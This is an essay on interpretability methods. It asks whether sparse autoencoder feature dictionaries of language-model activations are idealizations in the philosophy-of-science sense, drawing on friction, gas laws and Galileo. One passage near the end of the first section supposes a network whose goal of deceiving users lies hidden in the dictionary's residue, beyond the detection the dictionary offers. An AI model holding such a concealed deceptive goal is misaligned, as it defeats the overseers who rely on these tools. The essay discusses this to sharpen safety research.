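# Linear sparse features as scientific idealizations of neural network activations

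## Linear feature models of activations and the idea of idealization

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps are learned from examples, not chosen by a programmer, so nobody knows in advance what the steps accomplish. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Many of its researchers describe a network's internal state as a sum of a few features from a very large set, and they give each feature a meaning, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". This description is never exactly true, because the sum always leaves out part of the internal state and some of the assumptions behind it are false.

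Scientists in other fields often use descriptions they know to be false. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, and economists with fully rational agents. Philosophers of science call these deliberate falsehoods idealizations, and they have explained in some detail how a false model can still be informative. Whether the interpretability researchers' sums are also idealizations depends on exactly what the researchers claim with them and what counts as an idealization.

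### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and processes it in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called an activation. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. A list of four thousand numbers can likewise be treated as an arrow in a space of four thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies. The dot product compares two arrows by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For arrows of length one, it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

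Researchers call each number in the list a neuron, and most neurons don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called "polysemantic", and they make it close to hopeless to interpret the network one neuron at a time.

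A feature here means a direction in activation space that researchers count as one unit of what the network represents. Whether such units really exist is disputed. The best-known early evidence for them came from word embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Only this step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. For example, whether a passage is in French is a highly nonlinear function of its letters.

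The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do work this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reduces it to two statements: combining concepts adds their arrows, and the intensity of a concept corresponds to the length of its arrow. The hypothesis has a weak version, which covers some concepts, and a strong version, which covers all of them. There is a mechanical reason to expect something like it. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. Extracting a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers.

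The definition of a feature is less settled than the geometry. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, which depends on a network that nobody has built, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

### More features than dimensions

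A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer of a few thousand neurons could represent only a few thousand features, which seems far too few for everything a language model evidently represents. However, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not at right angles.

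If two feature directions overlap, the features interfere, because activity in one produces a faint false signal along the other's direction. Whether overlap is worth this interference depends on how often features occur together, as Elhage and colleagues showed with very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step after the readout can remove the faint false signals.

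Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from this that a real network noisily simulates a much larger network with the same features and no interference.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features at right angles each have their own neuron, and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, one on-off neuron serves four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8, if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2, or about 0.7, if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no superposition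 is involved.

### The equation and the sparse autoencoder

The linear sparse feature model puts these ideas into one line. For an activation x,

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + r

Here b is an offset that is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and together they form the dictionary. Each zᵢ is the strength of direction i on this input, and most are zero. The last term, r, is the residue, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

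The equation holds for any dictionary, even a random one, because r is defined as whatever the sum leaves out. It becomes a claim about the network only if we also assume that r is small, that few of the zᵢ are nonzero, and that the dᵢ correspond to something the network uses.

Researchers find the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few dictionary directions. Its encoder computes the strengths z from x by taking a weighted sum for each unit and replacing negative results with zero (a ReLU). Its decoder adds up the directions, scaled by their strengths, to give a reconstruction, x̂. Each unit, with its direction and activation value, is called a latent rather than a feature because it may not match a feature of the network. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries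 of 512 to 131,072 latents.

In its standard form, training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher sets. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum of the latents' strengths instead. This makes the estimated strengths too low. If a single direction is present at strength t, and t is greater than λ/2, the value of z that minimizes (t − z)² + λz is t − λ/2. The penalty therefore reduces every reported strength by the same amount, an effect called shrinkage.

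Several later designs avoid it. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths on each input; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for k. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it. A gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. JumpReLU dictionaries gave the best reconstructions at equal sparsity in the comparisons Barez and colleagues review, though they add that such gains do not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Related methods use the sparse sum to reproduce something other than the original activations. A transcoder, for example, predicts the output of a network component from its input.

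Two numbers summarize how well a dictionary does. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than guessing the mean every time. The other number is the average count of active latents per token, usually written L0. The two trade off against each other, and a good score on both still proves little. Sharkey and colleagues point to the extreme case of a dictionary so large that it has one latent for every data point. It would reach an FVU of zero with a single active latent each time, and it would be a copy of the data.

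### Three directions in a plane

A small case, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through, makes interference concrete. Put three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. Suppose that only the first feature is active, with strength 1, so that x = (1, 0). The dot products of x with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two values of −0.5 are interference, since those features are inactive. A ReLU sets both to zero, which gives the correct strengths 1, 0, 0. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is active at a time and its strength is never negative.

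Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the total squared overlap of n unit directions in m dimensions, which is 1.5 for three directions in two dimensions. The triangle has six ordered pairs at 0.25 each, so it meets the bound, and no other arrangement has less total squared overlap.

Suppose the first two features are active together, each at strength 1. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), and the three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the right two features remain at half their strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. This error comes from the way of reading, since someone who knew that at most two features were active could work out both strengths exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and x is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from one where nothing is active.

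Suppose that one input in ten has two active features and the rest have one, with all three directions equally common. The mean activation is then zero and every activation has length one. The squared error is 0.25 on a tenth of the inputs and zero on the others, so the FVU is 0.025, with an average of 1.1 active latents. The dictionary is excellent by the usual standards, even though its error is half as long as the activation on every input with two active features.

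Rarity greatly reduces such errors, but only for a reader that can discard small signals. Shi and colleagues put two features in a single dimension, at +1 and −1, and let each occur independently on a share p of the inputs. With p at 1%, a ReLU reader recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear reader recovers 50%, however rare the features are. These percentages measure recovery of the features' own values, so computing them requires already knowing the features. For a real language model, we can calculate only FVU, which measures recovery of the activation.

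### Five assumptions and their standing

To use the equation as a description of a network is to assume five things about that network. They are in very different shape.

The first is that each feature has one dimension, so only its strength can vary. This is false in general, since some features occupy a plane or trace a curve. Early formulations of the linear representation hypothesis included this assumption, but Sharkey and colleagues report that later work refuted it and that proponents restated the hypothesis without it. SAE latents still have one direction each. A milder version of the problem arises even when every feature has its own direction. *Spectral Superposition (2026)* describes a hypothetical game-playing network that stores "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in one plane, with "heads" and "tails" on a separate axis. The triangle reflects how the three moves relate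 to one another, which a plain list of five independent directions omits.

Additivity is approximately true for many features and false for some. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so an activation there is a sum of layer outputs. Additivity across features is the further claim that "French" contributes the same arrow whether or not "dog" is present. Two findings support it: simple linear readouts can detect a wide range of concepts, and adding a direction to an activation often shifts the network's behaviour as expected. But Barez and colleagues cite features that interact nonlinearly and features spread over several interacting subspaces. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

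The claim that only a few of a network's features are active at once is untested. The sparsity of an SAE is not evidence for it, because the researcher imposes that sparsity. A TopK SAE with k set to 32 will never show more than 32 active latents, even if 300 of the network's features are active. Bricken and colleagues justify the assumption with an old conjecture that many of the world's underlying variables are sparse, and with the observation that the few well-understood features look sparse. The toy networks lend it some indirect support, since they used superposition only when features were rare. A direct test would need a list of the network's features obtained by a method that does not assume sparsity.

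A fourth assumption is that one fixed dictionary serves for all inputs. The dictionaries that researchers train do not fit this assumption well. According to work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, SAEs trained on chat conversations have a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on general text mostly lack one. Barez and colleagues also report that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their latents. The network could still have a single correct dictionary that current methods miss, but no one has tested whether it does. Mathematicians have proved that dictionary learning recovers the true directions if these overlap little enough, but language models probably violate that condition.

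The last assumption, that the residue is negligible, is false for existing dictionaries. Researchers test it by replacing the network's activations with their reconstructions and running the rest of the network on those. When researchers at OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. For the much smaller GPT-2, a different group measured a 10% loss in performance with SAEs trained on text from the task at hand and a 40% loss with SAEs trained on the full range of text. The residue is also at least partly systematic. Sharkey and colleagues, who report all these results, add that a linear formula can predict much of its size and direction from the activation itself.

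### Idealization, abstraction and approximation

So the linear sparse feature model is certainly false in one respect and probably false in others, but that alone does not make it an idealization. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealization as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". Treating a surface as frictionless is therefore an idealization only if the person doing the calculation knows about the friction and chooses to leave it out. If they believe the surface has no friction, they have made a mistake.

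The London Tube map shows how idealization differs from abstraction and approximation. The map leaves out nearly all the streets and the depth of the tunnels. This is abstraction, or omission, and it does not make the map false. But the map also misrepresents the Underground by drawing the lines as straight segments at a few fixed angles and spacing the stations fairly evenly. Leicester Square and Covent Garden are about 260 metres apart, and visitors who trust the map take a train when they could walk in a few minutes. This distortion is idealization because the designer introduced it on purpose, to make it easier for passengers to count stops and find connections. Saying that the Underground has "about 270 stations" is approximation, an inexact statement about the Underground itself.

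According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, philosophers disagree about whether abstractions can contain falsehoods. Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith hold that they cannot, whereas Nancy Cartwright and others hold that they can, for instance by neglecting a factor that has a real causal influence. The entry also describes how John Norton distinguishes approximation from idealization by what the words refer to. "The pendulum on the wall has a period of roughly two seconds" is an approximation because it refers to the pendulum on the wall. Reasoning instead about a pendulum with a weightless string and all its mass at a single point is an idealization because it introduces a second system that stands in for the first.

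All three occur in interpretability research. A dictionary for one layer omits the other layers and the network's weights, which do the computing. The statement that a dictionary reconstructs a layer with an FVU of 0.1 is an approximate statement about that layer. Researchers introduce a second system when they drop the residue and reason about a network made of sparse features alone. Elhage and colleagues' larger network without interference is such a system, and it is as fictitious as the weightless string because nobody has built it.

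It is harder to establish that researchers intend the sum of features to be a falsehood. Some use it as a tool they know is imperfect, and others hope it literally describes how networks work. Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, though they saw the recurrence of similar features in different networks as some evidence that networks are really composed of them. For anyone who believes the sum is literally true, it is an ordinary hypothesis, and the results on multidimensional features and on the residue are evidence against it. The defence that "all models idealize" is available only to those who accept that the sum is false and can explain what purpose the falsehood serves.

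Weisberg's classification gives three purposes the idealization might serve. In Galilean idealization, scientists distort a system to make it tractable and expect to remove the distortions as their methods improve. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and don't plan to put the others back. In multiple-models idealization, they build several models that contradict one another, each good for some purposes, and don't expect a single best one to replace them. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, stress that each kind has its own justification, so a defence of one may be worthless for another. For example, a large residue is tolerable in a Galilean model if it shrinks with further work, but a minimalist model can tolerate one only if it contains nothing that makes a difference to the phenomenon.

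The questions are which of these justifications, if any, applies to the linear sparse feature model, which of the model's errors that justification allows one to ignore, and at what point the model stops describing the network at all. The answers matter in practice because researchers also draw conclusions from what a dictionary lacks. Suppose someone searches a dictionary for a latent that corresponds to deceiving the user, finds none, and infers that the network has no such goal. That inference is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the goal, if it existed, would not be in the residue.

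## Galilean idealization and the promise of later correction

The first of Weisberg's three kinds is named after *Galilean Idealization* (1985), in which the philosopher Ernan McMullin studied how Galileo simplified problems he could not solve in full. Scientists justify such a temporary distortion on pragmatic grounds, because the full calculation is too hard for now and they can add the complications back later. Interpretability researchers rely on the same reasoning when they call today's dictionaries a first step that better methods will correct. The strength of that defence depends on how likely the correction is, so it matters how much anyone knows about how to make it.

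### A block on a slope

Suppose that a block slides down a slope at an angle θ to the ground. Without friction it accelerates at g sin θ, where g is 9.81 m/s². With friction, the acceleration is

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where μ, the coefficient of friction, is the friction force divided by the force that presses the block against the slope. The frictionless value at 30 degrees is 4.905 m/s². A coefficient of 0.05 reduces it to about 4.48, a loss of 9%. If the coefficient is above tan 30°, or about 0.577, a block at rest does not slide at all.

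The same small coefficient can also be harmless or decisive, depending on the slope. Friction removes a share μ/tan θ of the frictionless acceleration:

| Angle | Acceleration without friction (m/s²) | Acceleration with μ = 0.05 (m/s²) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 8.50 | 8.25 | 3% |
| 30° | 4.91 | 4.48 | 9% |
| 10° | 1.70 | 1.22 | 28% |
| 5° | 0.86 | 0.37 | 57% |
| 2° | 0.34 | 0 (a block at rest stays put) | 100% |

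Anyone who can tolerate a 10% loss can ignore this much friction on slopes steeper than about 27 degrees. Those slopes are the frictionless model's regime of validity, the conditions under which its conclusions hold to a stated accuracy.

The regime also depends on which conclusion one wants. Galileo rolled balls down his slopes, and a solid ball that rolls without slipping accelerates at only five sevenths of g sin θ, or 3.50 m/s² at 30 degrees. The frictionless block therefore gives a badly wrong value for the ball's acceleration. But Galileo wanted to know how distance grows with time, and it grows with the square of the time for the ball and for the block with or without friction. His conclusion holds because leaving out friction or rolling changes the size of the acceleration but keeps it constant.

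This is a model case because the correction has a known form. Physicists can measure μ, put it into the formula and calculate how far the frictionless answer was off. Setting μ to zero recovers the ideal case.

### What makes a correction legitimate

McMullin distinguished two kinds of idealization. In "construct idealization" the scientist simplifies the model, as with the frictionless slope. In "causal idealization" the scientist simplifies the physical situation itself, usually by building an experiment that keeps disturbances out. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, divides construct idealization further. The modeller may know about a relevant feature and simplify or omit it, or may leave something unspecified, such as the internal structure of a particle, and fill it in as research proceeds.

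McMullin also drew a realist conclusion. He argued that if adding details back keeps improving a model, the original must have had roughly the right structure, because the technique would otherwise fail. Bakshi calls this "a cheap way out". The argument does have a weakness, since we learn whether a model had the right structure only after we try the corrections.

McMullin's account of Galilean idealization implies a useful restriction: corrections must have a reason behind them. He distrusted models that physicists had rescued with adjustments they could not justify theoretically, however well the results fitted. The linear sparse feature model can always be rescued in this way, because adding the residue r back to the sum of features restores any activation exactly without explaining what was missing.

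### Whether anyone has to put the details back

De-idealization means checking or correcting an idealized model by relating it to a less idealized one. In the slope example, this takes one extra term. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) argue that it is rarely so easy and that philosophers have wrongly pictured it as reversing idealization. Scientists don't start with a complete description of the world and strip it down, so there is no earlier, fuller version to return to.

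Their examples come from economics. An omitted factor may interact with the factors already in a model, so that adding it changes the rest. Factors too small to matter individually may matter together. Other assumptions are needed for the mathematics to work. An assumption can also conceal a much larger problem than it seems to. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a rational economic man with perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. He later acknowledged that this man was in effect a slot machine, with no intelligence, so correcting the model would require adding the ability to reason, not just some uncertainty.

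Knuuttila and Morgan divide the work of correcting an idealized model into four tasks. Modellers may have to recompose the model's parts, reformulate it in different mathematics, give its abstract concepts concrete content, or fit it to a particular situation. The last task may need repeating for each new situation. This already happens with sparse dictionaries, since an SAE trained on general text can lack the refusal latent that one trained on chat has. The assumptions behind sparse dictionaries also depend on one another. If a latent could have several dimensions, for example, "32 active latents" would mean something different, and the sparsity budget would need a new definition.

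The philosopher Angela Potochnik went further in 2017, arguing that idealizations are rampant and unchecked. In her view, scientists make little effort to remove them or even to control their influence, and some are permanent because nobody is trying to make those aspects of the representation more accurate.

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that no one can check a model against a full description of the world, because no one has one. But they argue that modellers should still check their models. They think it is enough to show that a model is close, in the respects that matter for its use, to something more realistic, which may itself contain false assumptions. They find that physicists do this in several ways.

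A check within a model varies a parameter. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas particles as if they had no volume and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

has a term for each: a measures the attraction and b the volume. As both go to zero, the ideal gas law returns. Physicists can therefore work out where the simpler law is safe, namely at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is still idealized, since it treats the particles as featureless hard spheres.

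To check between models, researchers look for the same feature in models built on different assumptions. The first exact solutions for black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry had produced the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions, without the symmetry, although they had to define a singularity differently.

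The third check compares successive versions of a model with measurements to see whether the errors shrink as the model improves, and whether their pattern indicates what to change. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut carried the same calculation one step further, and the extra terms accounted for the difference. A model can also fail this check, as the Bohr model of the atom did when its errors persisted through every refinement.

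Luo and Chua concede that a stricter reader might refuse to call all of these de-idealization. The label matters less than whether some such check is necessary, and on that they have the better argument. Scientists may often leave idealizations unchecked, as Potochnik observes, but that does not make an unchecked inference safe. Knuuttila and Morgan's warnings about the difficulty of checking still apply. Interpretability researchers lack a background theory, like the one gas physicists had, for identifying which factors the simple model omits. But unlike economists, they can read every number in the system they are modelling, change any of them and run the system again.

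### Features that curve

The assumption with the clearest route to correction is that each feature has only one dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace it with a more general model, the additive mixture of manifolds. A manifold here is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface, inside activation space. The model states that

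x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ

where each p is a point on a different manifold and only a few of the network's manifolds contribute to any one activation. The days of the week might lie on a circle, for instance, with the point for Wednesday between those for Tuesday and Thursday. If every manifold is a ray, meaning all the arrows that point in one direction whatever their length, then each p is a strength times a fixed direction, and the linear sparse feature model returns.

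The simpler model's error depends on how far a feature bends. As with ignoring friction, the error can be trivial in some cases and ruinous in others. Suppose a feature's arrow always has length one and swings evenly through an arc, and the model describes it with a single direction that points at the middle of the arc. When the arrow is at an angle φ of up to 90 degrees from the middle, the best strength is cos φ and the error has length sin φ. The average squared error is 1% of the arrow's squared length for an arc of 20 degrees and 18% for an arc of 90 degrees. For a full circle it is 75%, because strengths cannot be negative and the far half of the circle is therefore not reconstructed at all.

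An SAE may use more than one latent for a feature, so it can represent the circle in two ways. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart, like the triangle in the earlier example. Every point in the plane is a sum of non-negative multiples of at most two of them, so these three latents can reproduce the whole circle exactly. Or it can use a ring of 18 directions, each covering 20 degrees. Only one latent is then active at a time, but the reconstruction has a 1% error.

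Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture and the second tiling. In capture, one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point of the manifold to within a set error. Strictly, the group may be no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The limit for a circle is therefore two latents, but a circle that surrounds the origin needs at least three if strengths are non-negative. In tiling, each latent covers its own region. In the clean form, shattering, latents for different regions are almost never active together. In the messy form, dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the shape.

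They prove that capture follows if the reconstruction error is small, the dictionary contains k directions that span the manifold's k dimensions, and every two directions in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1) (one third for a circle). The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the strengths instead of the SAE's own encoder, so it shows that a good dictionary makes capture possible, but not that a trained SAE will achieve it.

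Bhalla and colleagues first built a test case with a known answer. They placed 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four. With fewer, unrelated manifolds had to share latents, and with many more, the SAEs moved toward dilution. So whether an SAE finds the right objects can depend on a setting that the researcher chooses. Bhalla and colleagues knew how many manifolds were active at once in their test case, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

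### Curves in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues used one layer of a real network, Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as "They are 40 years old" with every age from 1 to 99, and plotted the layer's activations along their directions of greatest variation. Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness.

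A smooth curve is not very surprising when only one quantity varies, and a plot cannot show that the network uses the curve. The steering experiment is better evidence that it does. For each concept, the researchers averaged the activations for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. The model's predictions changed smoothly from one day to the next, or from "cold" towards "hot", so position along the curve affects what the model does. However, the steering used averaged activations, not SAE latents, so it doesn't show that the latents divide the curves in a meaningful way.

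Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and analysed those with an FVU below 0.15. None of the types captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving with more latents, well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. Single latents responded to fragments of a manifold. In the helix of years, for example, some responded to a particular final digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

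One of these latents, which a researcher might label "years ending in 7" and count as a unit of the network, could equally be a piece of a larger object that the SAE has divided. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains several known failures of SAEs. Different training runs may divide the same shape differently, which would explain why their dictionaries share few latents. Steering with a single latent may also push an activation off the curve instead of along it.

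Bhalla and colleagues also tried to group latents that belong to the same manifold after training. Their method records which latents are active on each input, then fits a statistical model to estimate whether each pair tends to occur together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. Pairs with strong links of either sign probably belong to the same manifold. Applied to Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, related to measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the directions of the latents worked much less well, since latents for neighbouring stretches of a curve may not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

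Like the van der Waals equation, the additive mixture of manifolds is a correction that contains the simpler model as a special case and is more realistic in one identifiable respect, without being the final truth. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks satisfy it. Unlike the van der Waals equation, however, it has no equivalent of the constants a and b, which physicists can look up for a given gas. The arc calculation would give the error of the one-dimensional assumption for any feature, but only after someone had found the feature and measured how far it bends.

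### Building the curve into the dictionary

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, try to fix the problem during training. Where an ordinary latent takes one weighted sum of the activation's entries, a latent in a bilinear autoencoder adds up the squares of several:

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a direction and each λ is a weight, which may be negative. With two directions at right angles and both weights equal to 1, z is the same at every point of a circle centred on the origin. So one latent can respond to all seven days, and the researcher can work out which day it is from the two dot products v₁·x and v₂·x.

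The price is a change in what the autoencoder reconstructs. Its target is the table of all products of pairs of entries in x, written xxᵀ. This table is the same for x and −x, so the overall sign of the activation is lost. It also treats additive features differently. If x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, then

xxᵀ = z₁²d₁d₁ᵀ + z₂²d₂d₂ᵀ + z₁z₂(d₁d₂ᵀ + d₂d₁ᵀ)

The last term involves both features at once. Two features that add in the linear model therefore interact in the quadratic one, and a dictionary with one squared direction per feature cannot reproduce that interaction exactly. No setting of the bilinear autoencoder recovers the ordinary SAE the way μ = 0 recovers the frictionless slope. The bilinear autoencoder is a fairly thorough reformulation, in Knuuttila and Morgan's terms.

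Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen 3.5, a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The first allowed each latent one squared direction, the second a sparse combination of directions, and the third any combination. Reconstruction improved from each version to the next in every layer they tested. This alone is weak evidence that the network contains curved features, since each version has more freedom than the one before and would be expected to fit better. The form of the latents is more informative. In the second version, five dimensions captured most latents well and many needed only one, though a long tail had more complicated shapes. Dominant concepts were often approximately linear. A Galilean would hope for roughly this result, an idealization that is right about many cases and has identifiable exceptions.

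They also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. The individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Bhalla and colleagues found that the latents of ordinary SAEs also matched poorly across designs, although their combined descriptions of a given manifold matched well.

This is close to Luo and Chua's check between models, and the result supports subspaces and counts against single latents. The support for subspaces calls for some caution, because two autoencoders that both reconstruct the same activations well must, to some extent, capture the same main variation in them. The methods are also less independent than the different approaches to black holes were. But the low agreement between latents is hard to explain away, so a claim about one latent needs support from outside the dictionary.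 Dooms and colleagues have not provided that support for their own latents, and they leave to future work the test of removing a latent and seeing how the network's behaviour changes.

### Simplifying the network instead of the description

McMullin's causal idealization is another approach. Galileo could not produce a vacuum, so he compared falling bodies in thinner and thinner media. He noted in *Two New Sciences* (1638) that gold sinks in mercury while lead floats. In air, a gold ball is less than four fingers' breadth ahead of a copper one after falling a hundred cubits (several tens of metres). Since the differences shrank as the medium thinned, he concluded that all bodies would fall at the same speed in a vacuum.

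Researchers can do something comparable with neural networks because they build them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models from scratch while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the small circuit that remained, one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copied the result to the point where the text had to close.

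These networks come closer to the ideal of separate, meaningful units than ordinary ones do. But Gao and colleagues made the connections between units sparse, whereas the linear sparse feature model limits how many features are active at once. Their result shows that a network can perform such tasks with parts that people can understand, though ordinary networks, trained without that restriction, may perform them differently.

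Galileo's inference from air to vacuum and back worked because the same ball falls in both, under nearly the same pull, and the air only resists its motion. A restriction during training, however, helps determine which solution the network learns, so the sparse network might arrive at a method that the dense one never uses. To justify the comparison, researchers would need a series of networks with gradually more connections, in which the same mechanism remained recognizable and the departures from it followed some rule. They could then use that rule to correct for the added connections, as physicists use a law of air resistance to correct for the air when a body falls.

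Gao and colleagues trained linear maps between a sparse network and an existing dense one, so that they could carry over a change in an understood part of the sparse network to the dense one. They described the results as preliminary. They also found that sparser weights made models less capable at a given size, and that they could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The networks that best fit the ideal were therefore far smaller than the ones people most want to understand.

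### How far the promise is backed

Interpretability researchers have responded to the accumulating evidence of multidimensional features as Galilean idealizers should. They wrote down a more general model, tested existing SAEs against it and began to build replacements, rather than dismissing the evidence or declaring the linear model a harmless convention. This gives them a way to correct the assumption that each feature has one dimension, but no one has yet used it to produce a dictionary of curved features whose effects on behaviour have held up under testing.

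The other assumptions lack a comparable method of correction. No formula predicts how a dictionary's residue will change as the method improves, and part of the error has persisted as dictionaries have grown. There is also no accepted way to relax the assumption that few features are active at once, because this sparsity also makes the dictionary readable. A better fit to the activations is not enough to show progress, because Luo and Chua's third check requires errors to shrink on the quantities the model is supposed to predict, which here means the network's behaviour.

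The Galilean defence therefore supports the straightness of features much better than it supports ignoring the residue. A physicist who ignores friction can already calculate the correction, but someone who ignores the residue because later dictionaries will absorb it is relying on a forecast. Without that forecast, they would have to show that the residue makes no difference to what they are trying to explain.

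## Minimal models and whether sparse features make the difference

In minimalist idealization, the modeller keeps only the factors that make a difference to a phenomenon and permanently leaves out the rest. If sparse features were the factors that make a difference to a network's behaviour, researchers could ignore the part of the activations that the features don't capture, however large it was and however slowly it shrank. To defend sparse features this way, researchers need a test for which factors make a difference, and sparse features have to pass it.

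### Crossing out what the conclusion does not need

The philosopher Michael Strevens gives the best-developed account of difference-making in *Depth* (2011). He holds that a scientific explanation should include only as much causal detail as it needs to guarantee the phenomenon, or at least make it highly probable.

A red two-kilogram brick, thrown at ten metres per second, breaks a window. The procedure starts from a full causal model, a set of true statements from which the breaking follows in the way it actually happened. The breaking still follows if the modeller removes the brick's colour, so the colour makes no difference. It no longer follows without the throw, so the throw stays. The modeller can't remove the mass entirely, because a one-gram brick would bounce off, but can replace "two kilograms" with "heavy enough to break glass at that speed". The remaining statements describe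 the difference-makers.

A model can be too general. "Either a brick hit the window or a gas main exploded" guarantees a broken window and covers more cases than "a brick hit the window", but it is a worse explanation. Strevens therefore asks for the best balance of generality, accuracy and cohesion, where cohesion means that all the situations a model covers must be causally alike. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he gives no way to measure these qualities or weigh them against each other. This gap matters when applying the account to a new kind of system, where nobody has settled intuitions about how much detail is enough.

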